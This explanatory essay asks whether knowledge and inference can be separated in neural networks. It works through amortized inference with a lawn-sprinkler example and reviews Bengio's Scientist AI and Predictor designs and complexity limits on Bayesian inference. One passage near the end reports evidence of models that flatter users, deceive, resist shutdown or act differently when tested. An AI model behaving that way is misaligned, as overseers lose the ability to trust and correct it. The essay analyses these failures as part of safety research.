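# Whether Knowledge and Inference Can Be Separated in Deep Learning

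## What it means for knowledge and inference to be entangled

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure starts with random weights, runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Deep learning uses this procedure to train networks with many layers. What a network has learned by the end of training is stored in its weights.

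Some of what a model learns is about the world, such as that Paris is in France or that a dropped cup falls. It also learns how to draw conclusions from information, such as by combining two facts or ruling out an explanation. Ordinary training does nothing to keep the two apart, and whether another kind of training could is an open question. If facts were stored separately, people could correct them without retraining anything, and the part that reasons might be fairly small. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has called such a reasoner a "cognitive core".

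### The basic terms

Knowledge is what a system holds to be true of the world, both particular facts and general rules. Inference is computing the answer to a question from that knowledge and the information in the question. In the blog post *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his doctoral student Edward Hu write the target of inference as P(solution | query, knowledge), the probability of each possible answer given the question and the knowledge. This notation is useful because it lists knowledge separately. An actual network may receive the knowledge as an input or have it spread through its weights, and much of the subject concerns this difference.

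A world model is a representation of how the world works that can be used to predict or generate observations. People use the term loosely. Gary Marcus's definition, which *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes with approval, amounts to any software's model of the world, and authors do not always specify whether they mean physics alone or people and societies too. A knowledge base is any store of knowledge that someone can read, change or replace apart from the procedure that uses it. That procedure, whether a hand-written program or a trained network, is the inference engine. Both terms come from the expert systems of the 1980s, in which programmers wrote facts and rules into one component and a second component applied them. Separation was the normal design then, but it is uncertain how much of it is still possible once the system has to learn.

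### Six numbers about a lawn

Suppose it rains on a given day with probability 0.2, and a sprinkler runs with probability 0.1, independently of the rain. The grass is wet with probability 0.99 if both happen, 0.9 if it only rains, 0.8 if only the sprinkler runs, and 0 if neither happens. These six numbers are the knowledge, but none of them is the probability that it rained given that the grass is wet. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses wet grass to illustrate the same difficulty. The chance of wet grass given rain is easy to state, but working out the chance of rain given wet grass requires considering every other way the grass could have become wet.

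With two possible causes, there are four cases. For each case, we multiply its probability by the probability that the grass is wet in that case.

| Case | Probability of the case | Chance of wet grass | Product | Product if the sprinkler's probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.099 |
| Rain only | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.09 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.32 |
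| Neither | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original products sum to 0.2458, the overall chance of wet grass. The two rows with rain contribute 0.1818 of that, so the probability of rain given wet grass is 0.1818 / 0.2458, or about 0.74. The same table also gives the probability that the sprinkler ran, given wet grass, which is about 0.34. If the person also sees the sprinkler running, the probability of rain drops to about 0.24, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water.

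Now the owner resets the sprinkler to run every other day. This changes one of the six numbers, the sprinkler's probability, to 0.5. The products in the last column now sum to 0.509, of which rain contributes 0.189, so the right answer falls to about 0.37. In general, if the sprinkler runs with probability s, the answer is (0.18 + 0.018s) / (0.18 + 0.658s).

Suppose two machines could answer this question before the change. One is a program that takes the six numbers as input and calculates the probability of rain. When the sprinkler's number is changed from 0.1 to 0.5, it returns 0.37. The other is a small network trained on records of the old garden, with "wet" or "dry" as the input and the probability of rain as the output. Its error is smallest when it outputs the frequency of rain among wet days, so for "wet" it outputs 0.74. It keeps doing so after the owner resets the sprinkler, until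 someone retrains it on new days. No one could fix it by finding the sprinkler's 0.1 in its weights and overwriting it, because training didn't require it to store that number. Many other combinations of sprinkler and weather would have led to the same 0.74.

The program is a general engine that takes the knowledge as an input, so the knowledge can change without retraining. The network is more specialised, because it is built or trained for one body of knowledge, which its weights come to reflect.

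### Why anyone would want the specialised kind

Going through the cases is quick with two causes but impractical with many. Suppose there are 40 yes/no variables, and someone observes one and asks about another. The remaining 38 can take 2^38 combinations of values, about 2.7 × 10^11, and plain enumeration sums over all of them for each value of the answer. At a billion combinations a second, each sum would take under five minutes. With ten more variables, it would take more than three days.

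Many methods that improve on enumeration still search or sample through the possible explanations afresh for each question. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014), a cognitive science paper, calls almost all the standard algorithms "memoryless", meaning that answering the same question twice takes twice as much computation. Amortized inference instead trains a network once, with a lot of computation, so that it can then answer quickly without a search for each question. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes this as doing computation up front to support rapid answers later. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used an estimated 433 megawatt-hours. Once trained, it can produce a piece of text on a single processor with less energy than it takes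 to boil water for a cup of tea.

People seem to make a similar trade-off. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, describe someone learning the grammar of a foreign language, who at first applies the rules consciously and slowly. With practice the rules become habit, and the speaker may forget them. If a rule then changes, the speaker has to go back to applying it slowly and deliberately for a while. The sprinkler network has the same problem but no slow method to fall back on.

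Reusing earlier computations also introduces bias. In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) told 84 participants that a photograph showed, say, a table, and asked how likely it was to show other things as well. Some participants were asked simply about "an object beginning with C". Others got a version that first named unlikely examples, such as a cow or a canoe, which lowered their estimates. Everyone then answered a plainly worded question about objects beginning with C or R, and those who had seen the unlikely examples again gave lower estimates. (Likely examples raised the first estimate but had no clear effect on the second.) The participants had apparently reused part of an earlier computation, including its errors, instead of starting again from what they knew about rooms with tables.

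### General and specialised engines in practice

Scientists use networks like the one stuck at 0.74. In simulation-based inference, a researcher draws parameter values from a prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing any data), runs a simulator on each, and trains a network to infer the parameters from the simulated data. The network's output approximates the posterior, the probabilities of the possible parameter values given the data. *PriorGuide* (Yang, Rissanen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this ties the network to the prior that generated its training examples, so using a new prior has traditionally meant retraining from scratch.

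Their method avoids retraining for diffusion models, and the same idea works for the lawn example. Suppose the network had learned the posterior over all the cases, not just the probability of rain. For wet grass, that is 0.08 for both causes, 0.66 for rain only and 0.26 for the sprinkler only. Changing the sprinkler's prior probability of being on from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the "on" cases 5 times as probable as before (0.5 / 0.1) and the "off" case 0.56 times as probable (0.5 / 0.9). Multiplying each posterior figure by its ratio and rescaling them to sum to one gives a total of 0.37 for the two cases with rain, which is correct. A specialised engine can therefore sometimes be corrected without retraining. But the correction requires both the old prior and the new one, kept outside the network, and Yang and colleagues add that the new prior must favour regions that the training examples covered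 reasonably well.

Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, built something much closer to a general engine. Networks of this sort usually compute a function f(y) of the observations y, but theirs computes f(y, m), where m describes the probabilistic model itself as a list of components, each with a type and numerical settings. For each training example, they drew a random model, drew values for its latent variables (unobserved quantities that help to explain the observations), and generated data from those values. They then trained the network to assign high probability to the values that had produced the data. The resulting network, with 4.55 million weights, handles models that were not in its training data in a single pass. They report that, with some extra sampling to refine its answers, it matches much longer runs of standard methods using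 a fraction of the computation.

Even here, generality has limits. The components must come from a fixed list of types, training covered at most 16 latent variables and 256 observations, and a new type of component requires a small added module and more training. These limits fit a definition in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025), which notes that researchers use "amortized" inconsistently. By that definition, a learner is amortized only with respect to a stated range of inputs and contexts, and only if it answers anywhere in that range without further training. A general engine is then one whose range includes different bodies of knowledge, and it is more or less general depending on how many it includes.

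A network can answer new kinds of question while its knowledge and inference remain entangled. *Learning undirected models via query training* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Lehrach and George, 2019) proposes a network that can answer kinds of question it never saw in training, whereas the usual design answers only one kind. Its knowledge still comes from the training data and sits in its weights. A lawn network of this kind could estimate the chance that the sprinkler ran as well as the chance of rain, but after the reset it would get both wrong. *Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2022) describes networks that generalise across both questions and a family of models, including members of the family absent from training.

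### What next-token training does

A language model learns by predicting text. The training program gives it the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The largest training runs repeat this over trillions of tokens.

The sentence "Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1903 and her second eight years later, in" continues with 1911. A model can predict this by recalling the date of the second prize or by adding eight to 1903. Either way, training reinforces whatever combination of weights produced the correct answer. It doesn't label some weight adjustments as facts and others as arithmetic, or direct them to different parts of the model. Predicting most text takes some mixture of recall and inference.

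Chen (2023), in *Large Knowledge Model*, describes the outcome as knowledge from text compressed into the network's parameters, and contrasts it with a knowledge graph, an explicit network of entities and the relations between them. The graph is accurate and readable but hard to extend to everything people write about, while the language model covers far more but is hard to inspect. Chen lists disentangling the knowledge base from the model as an open challenge. Bengio and Hu go further and see merging the two as a weakness in how such models reason.

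### Three senses of "entangled"

In the most literal sense, knowledge and inference are entangled when the same weights store the facts and carry out the reasoning. Separating them would mean that someone could edit the knowledge and get correctly changed answers without changing the engine's weights. Emptying the knowledge store should also remove the facts but preserve the ability to reason about facts supplied in the question. Keeping the knowledge in a separate file is not enough. If the six numbers were stored in a spreadsheet, for example, changing them there would not change the trained lawn network's answer.

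Knowledge and inference can also be entangled through shared training data. A language model learns facts and ways of reasoning from the same sentences, so it is hard to tell how many of the facts it needed in order to learn to reason. Separation here would mean training the engine on examples that carry no information about the world it will later reason about. One could invent a million gardens, each with six numbers drawn at random, and train a network to answer questions about a garden when given its numbers. The network would learn how to weigh causes against each other but nothing about any real sprinkler. Synthetic data (examples that a program or model generates) do not guarantee this separation. If the examples are days simulated from the original six numbers, the network never sees a weather record, but the sprinkler's 0.1 affects the simulated days just as it affected the real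 ones, and the network still ends up at 0.74.

Entanglement can also lie in the procedure, when the best way of reasoning depends on the content of the knowledge. For example, if forty yes/no variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, summing out one variable at a time gives the exact answer in a couple of hundred multiplications, with no need to go through 2.7 × 10^11 combinations. This shortcut doesn't work when every variable depends directly on every other. Full separation in this sense would require a single inference engine that, with the same amount of computing, did as well on any body of knowledge as an engine tuned to it. This is a severe standard, and engines can meet it to different degrees. A general engine can still depend on content to some extent, because a program can inspect the structure of the knowledge it receives and choose its method accordingly.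 The problem arises when the engine adapted during training and cannot adapt again without more training. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2019) proposed that human judgement works partly like this. In their model, a learned inference procedure adapts to the questions it usually receives, which explains when people give too little weight to prior knowledge and when they give too little to new data. By changing the mix of questions in an experiment, they could control which of these errors people made.

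A system can be separate in one of these senses and entangled in another. Ko and Domke's network takes its model as an input and was trained on randomly drawn models, so within its range neither its weights nor its training data tie it to a particular one. But its answers are always Gaussians (bell curves, in one or more dimensions), which suit some models much better than others, so how well it works still depends on which model it is given. A language model that looks up documents before answering has its facts in those documents, where anyone can edit them. But the network that reads the documents usually learned to read from text full of similar facts, so its weights hold a second copy of many of the documents' facts, and that copy doesn't change when someone corrects a document.

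## Bengio's proposal to train a world model and an inference engine separately

Yoshua Bengio has developed this idea in three proposals: a sketch in a 2023 essay with Hu, a 2025 research plan with a larger group, called Scientist AI, and a revised design in July 2026. None reports results from a trained system of the kind it describes, so the case for them rests on argument.

### Opposite demands on one network

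Bengio and Hu write in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that reasoning is knowledge plus inference, and that the two call for different kinds of network.

The world model should contain only what is needed to explain the observations. Real observations are limited, and a network with much more capacity than the data can constrain may overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the data and then fails on new cases. The essay also recommends building the world model from reusable pieces. For example, a driver who moves to a country where cars keep to the left can change one rule and keep the rest.

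The inference engine has to find good answers among an enormous number of candidates, and a larger network can come closer to the ideal answer. A large network needs many training examples, which the training program can generate instead of collecting them from the world. The program can pose a question, have the engine propose an answer, calculate how well the answer agrees with the world model, and adjust the engine's weights. If the question were how to make fluffy brioche, the program would check whether the proposed recipe fits everything in the world model about baking. Nobody needs to have asked the question before, so only the computing budget limits the number of training questions.

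One form that Bengio and Hu suggest for the world model is an energy function E(query, solution), a network whose output is low when a solution fits a query and high when it doesn't. The usual way to turn energies into probabilities is

P(solution | query) = exp(−E(query, solution)) / Z(query)

where Z(query) is the sum of exp(−E) over every possible solution. Scoring one candidate takes a single pass through the network. Computing Z means scoring all of them, which is impossible for something like a recipe or a molecule, and the engine's training is meant to make this unnecessary.

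An ordinary language model uses one network both to model the world and to do inference, which Bengio and Hu call an Achilles' heel. The network has to be large to do inference well, and its size lets it store a needlessly complicated picture of the world. They suggest this is why language models sometimes fail on new observations that people handle easily. The explanation is plausible, but the essay has no experiment comparing a merged system with a separated one trained on the same data. Large networks can also generalise well. The 2025 plan, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, grants that current networks do so excellently on data like their training data. The case for separation therefore depends on how well each design generalises when conditions change.

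### Weighing theories by length and fit

In the 2025 plan, a world model generates many competing theories, each a causal account of some part of the world, and an "inference machine" answers questions by taking all of them into account. Bengio and his twelve co-authors describe the mathematics in words, but it is easy to write in standard notation.

Let L(T) be the number of bits needed to write down theory T in some chosen language. The prior probability of a theory is proportional to 2^(−L(T)), so each extra bit halves it. After data D arrive, the posterior probability of the theory is

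P(T | D) = 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T) / (the same product summed over all theories)

where P(D | T) is the probability of the data if the theory is true. A theory does well if it is short and makes the data unsurprising.

Suppose there are only two theories about a sprinkler. The random theory, which takes 10 bits to write, is that it runs each day with probability 1/2. The timer theory, which takes 14 bits, is that it runs every third day starting with the first. Before any observations, the random theory is 2^4 = 16 times as probable as the timer theory. Then someone records the sprinkler in the repeating pattern on, off, off. Under the random theory, each day's record has probability 1/2, while under the timer theory the whole record has probability 1.

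| Days observed | Score of random theory | Score of timer theory | Posterior of random theory | Posterior of timer theory | Chance that it runs the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The last column is the posterior predictive, the probability of an answer y to a question x averaged over the theories:

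P(y | x, D) = sum over T of P(T | D) × P(y | x, T)

After three days, the weighted average is 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 1 = 0.67. Using only the most probable theory would give 0.5, and using only the theory that fits best would give 1. Bengio and his co-authors want the average for safety. If one of two equally good theories predicts that an action will do harm, a system that relied only on the other would report no danger.

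The theories' lengths depend on the language they are written in, which the plan leaves open. In a language with a short word for "every third day", the timer theory might take 11 bits and lead after three observations.

### How a GFlowNet samples theories

No one can fill in a table like this for a realistic number of theories. The plan is to train a network that generates theories piece by piece, producing each one with roughly its posterior probability. Bengio's group favours the GFlowNet, or generative flow network, which learns to build objects with probability proportional to a given score. For theories, the score is R(T) = 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T), which is the numerator of the posterior formula, so computing it doesn't require the sum over all theories.

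There are several GFlowNet training objectives. A common one, trajectory balance, takes a simple form when each theory can be written in only one order, such as left to right:

loss(T) = (log Z + log q(T) − log R(T))²

Here q(T) is the probability that the network writes T, found by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, and Z is a single number that training adjusts along with the weights. (When different orders of steps can lead to the same object, as with adding atoms to a molecule, the loss has another term for the steps taken in reverse.)

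If the loss is zero for every theory T, then Z × q(T) = R(T). The probabilities q(T) must sum to one, so Z equals the sum of all the scores, and q(T) equals the posterior, R(T) divided by that sum. Z is learned during training, without adding up the scores. In the sprinkler example after three days, the scores are 2 and 1 (leaving out a common factor), so Z is 3 and the network writes the random theory two-thirds of the time.

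This guarantee holds only if the loss is zero on every possible theory, including those the network never writes. Suppose the network always wrote the random theory and Z settled at 2. Its loss would be zero on everything it produced, but it would have missed the timer theory, and a system relying on it would put the chance of the sprinkler running on the fourth day at 0.5. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the difficulty to finding all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. Training can try out theories to which the network currently assigns a low probability, and it can start from theories that human scientists have already proposed, but neither guarantees finding the best one. With finite computing, a low measured loss is therefore weaker evidence than the theorem about zero loss might suggest. Researchers have used these methods only in narrow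 domains, on theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading language models to generate.

### Training the engine on simulated worlds

Once the world model can supply theories, the inference engine can learn from simulated examples. A training program draws a theory from the world model and simulates a situation in which the theory holds. It turns part of the situation into a question x and another part into the answer y, then adjusts the engine to give y a higher probability when asked x. The program then repeats the process with another theory.

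The average of −log q(y | x) over such examples is lowest when q(y | x) equals the posterior predictive. In the sprinkler example, after three days, two-thirds of the simulated gardens follow the random theory and one-third follow the timer theory. The sprinkler runs on the fourth day in half of the random-theory gardens and all of the timer-theory gardens, which is two-thirds of the total, so the engine learns to output 0.67. It doesn't need to evaluate the theories one at a time to compute its output.

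This also works when the question contains evidence about the theories. Suppose the question includes the fact that the sprinkler ran on the fourth day. Among the simulated gardens where this happened, half follow each theory, so the correct probability that it also runs on the seventh day is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. An engine trained on enough questions of this form would learn that answer too.

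Training on real examples stops helping when the examples run out. The Scientist AI engine trains on simulations, so it can keep getting closer to the posterior predictive as long as there is enough computing power for a bigger network and more simulations. The plan therefore distinguishes between uncertainty due to a lack of data and "computational uncertainty", which further training could remove.

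But simulations can't correct the world model they came from. If every theory the world model generates omits the leaking pipe next to the lawn, more training will only make the engine reproduce that omission more exactly. Averaging over theories protects against mistakes that only some of them make, not mistakes they all share. As the plan itself notes, methods with an explicit world model dominate in games and simulators, where programmers supply the rules, but have generally done less well where the system must learn them.

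### The argument that knowledge is short and inference is large

Training the two separately should require less real data if world models are typically much simpler than the inference engines that use them. The rules of Go fit on about a page of code, but playing it well takes a large network. The laws of physics are a few equations, but using them to calculate the properties of a large molecule exactly is impractical. If this pattern is typical, a system needs only enough real data to identify the world model, which can then generate the rest of the data for training the inference engine.

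A textbook bound shows how much length matters. Suppose a learner considers every rule that L bits can describe, one of these is correct, and the learner picks any rule that agrees with all of its examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases of the same kind, as long as the number of independent examples is at least

(L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

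If the learner needs only the rules, and they fit on a page of code with 1,000 characters, it has about 8,000 bits to learn. With ε and δ both at 1%, around 555,000 examples are enough. If it instead has to learn the whole engine from real data, by fixing ten million weights of 16 bits each, the bound rises to about 11 billion examples.

The comparison somewhat overstates the proposal's advantage. The bound gives a number of examples that is always enough, but large networks often learn from far fewer. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to find the right page of code among 2^8000 candidates, which is the search problem the GFlowNet is supposed to handle.

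A more basic problem is that Go and physics consist of rules, while much of what people want an AI system to know consists of particular facts that no short theory implies, such as the capital of Mongolia or the side effects of a drug. Storing these facts takes a lot of space, but answering questions about them takes only trivial inference. The 2025 plan partly answers this by noting that Wikipedia, or even all scientific publications, is small next to the text used to train current language models. A world model with many facts might therefore still be smaller than a good engine for hard questions. The plan doesn't claim to prove the general pattern, only that it seems to hold and probably has an explanation.

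They also point out that people write about as well as ChatGPT after reading far less text. This suggests that it is possible to learn from less text, but not that people do so by keeping a world model separate from an inference engine.

### Why costly theories lose out

So far the world model has seemed independent of the engine. In practice, to score a theory someone has to compute P(D | T), the probability of the data under it, and theories usually mention things that nobody observed. If z stands for the unobserved things, then

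P(D | T) = sum over z of P(D, z | T)

and this sum is as hard as any other inference. At scale, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the inference machine would itself have to estimate it.

A theory that takes a lot of computing to use typically gives high probability to only a few detailed configurations of the world. An inference engine with limited computing will miss many of the configurations that account for the data, and so underestimate how well the theory explains it. Even if the theory is true, its score drops by a factor of 1,000 if the engine finds only a thousandth of the total probability, about the same penalty as making the theory ten bits longer.

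Bengio and his co-authors use this to explain why science has levels. The equations of quantum physics predict small systems well, but for larger molecules they require too much computation. Chemical theories work better there, despite being less general and less exact, because they make usable predictions with a reasonable amount of computation. The same trade-off occurs between chemistry and biology.

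This is a persuasive account of real science, but it weakens the separation. The engine's limits influence which theories the world model keeps, so a stronger engine could change the world model even without new data. These limits also increase how much the world model has to store. Quantum physics in principle implies the facts of chemistry, but a system with limited computing power has to store those facts too, in effect saving the results of difficult inferences as knowledge. The world model's content would still depend on the inference procedure even if the two parts were in separate networks and learned from separate data.

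### What happens when the knowledge changes

The trained inference machine is specialised because its synthetic training examples come from theories about the actual world, sampled in proportion to their posterior probability, and its weights encode an average over those theories. Deleting the world model after training would not change the machine's answers. The two parts are therefore much more separate during training, when they have different tasks and data, than at run time.

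The engine therefore goes out of date, as the trained lawn network did after the sprinkler's reset. In the example with two sprinkler theories, three more days of records raise the correct answer for day seven from 0.67 to 0.90. Rescoring the theories updates the world model, but the engine needs training on new simulations unless the question includes the new records.

This kind of retraining is still better than retraining a language model. No one has to collect text that reflects the change, because the updated theories can generate as many examples as needed. People can also read the theories to see what changed. But retraining still takes compute, and a large engine takes more compute to train than any other part of the system.

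The plan does leave room for a more general engine. If a question assumes that a particular theory is true, the engine should use that theory instead of the average. The proposed method for choosing experiments relies on this, since the system predicts an outcome on the assumption that a sampled theory is correct. An operator could also avoid retraining by sampling theories from the new posterior, putting each one in the question, and averaging the answers. This would work only for theories reasonably similar to those in the engine's training, and it would lose some of the speed that made amortized inference attractive.

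### The Predictor of 2026

By November 2025 the design had changed. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described a single network that estimates the probability of a statement, given some context and the whole dataset. He had by then founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) published the detailed version the following July in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

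The central component is now the Predictor, written Q. It receives a context x and a statement y in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and returns a probability that y is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05. The target is the posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where P_0 is the prior and D_n is a dataset of n observations. Training minimises a quantity J(Q) that must be zero when Q matches this posterior on every question and positive otherwise.

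The dataset has to be "contextualized", meaning that software would convert raw text into two kinds of statements. Direct measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems appear as facts. Nearly everything else appears as a record that someone made a claim, with the source and date. For example, the dataset would state as fact that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ made a certain claim in 2025, but the claim itself would be a latent variable whose truth the Predictor has to estimate. For each recorded claim, training must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations of why someone made it. The reason is practical, Bengio said in his talk, because few records are certain enough to count as facts and the Predictor would otherwise get little practice in judging what is true.

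Another network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might help with a question. The Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true, answers the question under each possibility, and averages the results. For example, if the question is whether it rained, given that the grass is wet, the Explainer might propose "the sprinkler ran". With the numbers from the original garden, a good Predictor would give this a probability of 0.34. It would put the chance of rain at 0.24 if the sprinkler ran and at 1 if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.34 × 0.24 + 0.66 × 1 = 0.74, which is the correct answer. For harder questions, the proposed statements could form something like a proof sketch.

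All three probabilities in that average come from the Predictor's weights, so its answer would also be wrong if the sprinkler had been reset and the context didn't mention it.

### How much of the world model is left

The mathematics of the 2026 design still includes a world model. Bengio and colleagues define a causal model W as a program that lists, for each statement, its direct causes and how they determine whether it is true. The posterior gives each W a weight, and the suggested prior again favours short descriptions. Each W also counts as a true-or-false variable, so in principle someone could extend the system to answer questions about W.

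The world model has mostly disappeared as a component. The 2025 plan had one network to generate theories and another to answer questions, whereas in 2026 the Predictor both answers questions and holds the knowledge. The Explainer is the closest thing to the old theory generator, since it can propose both statements and the causal links between them. But Bengio and colleagues describe it as a way to save computation, "not an independent source of truth". LawZero expects the Predictor to learn a model of the world because accurate prediction requires one, which is also a common view of language models. The world model is therefore a hoped-for result of training rather than a part that someone builds.

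Bengio and colleagues partly return to the earlier separation when they describe a possible training objective with two terms. The first term fits beliefs that explain the past data, and the second derives predictions about future consequences from those beliefs. A "stop-gradient", an instruction that blocks weight adjustments from passing through a given point, keeps the second term from altering the explanatory beliefs. This resembles a world model that learns from data and an engine that learns from the world model. However, the design is meant to prevent the system from adopting beliefs because of their consequences, and both sets of beliefs belong to the same Predictor.

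New knowledge therefore reaches the system in two ways. A user can put it in the context, as with a language model's prompt, or the developers can add it to a larger dataset for a later training run. The design deliberately keeps the observed effects of the Predictor's answers out of the current run, because including them could reward answers for their effects. A separate, editable world model would have made corrections easier, but the 2026 paper focuses mainly on honesty, and the distinction it draws most carefully is between a fact and someone's claim about it.

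The Predictor also isn't meant to start from a pretrained language model, although that would be the easiest way to get a network that understands language. Its factual statements are supposed to get their meaning from contextualized data, and ordinary pretraining mixes facts with claims. Bengio and colleagues do suggest fine-tuning a pretrained model on contextualized data as an experiment, to see whether the approach improves safety and reasoning.

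### Requirements and assumptions in the 2026 design

Much of the 2026 paper describes the requirements a working system would have to meet. The paper clearly labels these requirements and its assumptions, and the design depends on several that nobody has yet tested in such a system.

| What the design needs | What the paper offers |
|---|---|
| Software that turns raw text into contextualized records | A list of requirements, without a finished algorithm |
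| A training objective with its only minimum at the posterior | A requirement |
| Facts about the world, and not only reports of claims, as the main explanations of the data | An informal argument, with a proposal to inspect what the Explainer suggests |
| Statements that the Predictor interprets in their intended sense | An informal argument, with a proposal to test paraphrases, translations and contradictions |
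| Answers that converge on the posterior for the questions people ask | An assumption |
| Predictive ability comparable to a language model's | An argument that it is possible in principle, without an experiment |

Given the convergence assumption, the paper proves that answers far more confident than the posterior become rare as training continues. This is useful, but most of the difficulty lies in the assumption. By the paper's safety theorem, the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones at any given level of loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. The theorem doesn't directly address whether knowledge and inference can be separated.

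Interpretation may be the hardest of these premises to guarantee. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be difficult, he said that the meaning of latent variables could drift during training. "The sprinkler ran" might come to stand for whatever hidden quantity best predicts the data. He has arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested tests that compare the system's use of words with an ordinary language model's. A readable knowledge base in such a system would face the same problem, because editing a sentence doesn't help if the sentence has a different meaning in the engine.

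### Whether reasoning requires goals

A reasonable objection is that a system designed to have no goals will reason badly, however accurate its probabilities are, because reasoning requires decisions that serve a purpose. A mathematician has to decide which lemma to try next, and a doctor which test to order.

Amortization partly answers this, because the engine does much of the choosing during training, when it learns which explanations tend to matter, and so has less to decide for each question. Under the 2025 plan, it could take extra time on harder questions to generate short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of the answer. Reducing uncertainty is a kind of goal, but it concerns a calculation and doesn't require a preference for any state of the world. The 2026 design puts any further initiative, including what creative thought requires, into ordinary program code that calls the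 Predictor and that people can inspect.

This seems enough to answer the claim that reasoning is impossible without goals about the world, but it is less convincing on efficiency. In a long proof, each choice depends on what earlier attempts revealed, and strong performance may require training the system on whether whole sequences of choices succeed. Such training could reward success within a calculation without rewarding effects on the world, but no one has shown that the proposed system could compete if trained this way.

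The objection also matters for separating knowledge from inference, because learning what to consider is another way the inference engine acquires knowledge of the subject. An Explainer that has learned to propose sprinklers when the grass is wet has learned something about gardens, and it may never propose a burst pipe if none appeared in its training. Correcting the Predictor's probabilities for burst pipes wouldn't help if the Explainer never proposes one.

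### The doubt about scaling since 2023

Bengio and Hu wrote in 2023 that further scaling was unlikely to fix the reliability problems of language models. Their main evidence was the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Many of the winning tasks involved some kind of reasoning, and Bengio and Hu concluded that robust, human-level reasoning would need additional built-in assumptions about how to learn.

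The prediction now looks wrong about reasoning ability. Two years later, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, with Bengio as lead author, described AI systems as better than the vast majority of people at mathematics and programming competitions. It also attributed a decade of consistent improvement to increases in scale and reported little sign of progress slowing. Models have since become considerably better at mathematics without a separate world model, so a single network that merges knowledge and inference can evidently reason very well.

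The growth of networks wasn't the only cause. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which the 2025 plan cites, write out intermediate steps before answering, so they use more computation on each question. The 2023 essay had suggested a similar short-term measure, giving language models an "inner voice", a hidden sequence of thoughts that helps explain the visible words. Bengio and Hu were therefore partly right that something beyond larger networks would help, but what worked didn't require the long-term change they recommended.

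Bengio and colleagues' concern about reliability has held up better, although the failures that worry them have changed. They cite recent evidence of models that flatter users, deceive, resist being shut down, or behave differently when they detect a test. These are failures of honesty and control more than of reasoning, and the 2026 paper attributes them to training models to imitate and please people, not to knowledge and inference sharing weights. These failures may be good reasons to build a Predictor trained on contextualized data, but they do little to support the 2023 claim that one network can't serve both aims.

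## What complexity theory and hand-built knowledge bases show about a general inference engine

Bengio's proposal depends on doing much of the work of inference during training. Long before deep learning, computer scientists asked how much of this work an engine can do in advance, and how closely it must then fit one body of knowledge. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, sets limits that apply to both trained and hand-written engines. From the 1970s on, programmers also built systems that were designed to keep knowledge and inference separate, and some found places where the separation failed.

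### Why inference is hard

A Bayesian network is a standard way to write down probabilistic knowledge. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. The rain and sprinkler example is a Bayesian network with three variables. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as fitting a school timetable around a list of constraints. A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for exact inference exists.

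Proofs of this kind turn a puzzle into a network. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) represents each unknown in the puzzle as a variable whose values are all equally likely. Each constraint becomes a variable that is true exactly when the unknowns satisfy it, and further variables combine these into one final variable that is true only if every constraint holds. The paper's example has four unknowns, each with three possible values, and four constraints. Three of the 81 combinations satisfy all the constraints, so the final variable is true with probability 3/81, or about 0.037. If the puzzle had no solution, the probability would be exactly zero. A program that could quickly compute such probabilities for any network could therefore quickly determine whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution.

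It could also count the solutions, since multiplying the probability by 81 gives 3. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists. Chavez and Cooper (1990), in *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks*, therefore place inference among the hard counting problems and add that Cooper's result had led researchers to turn to approximate methods.

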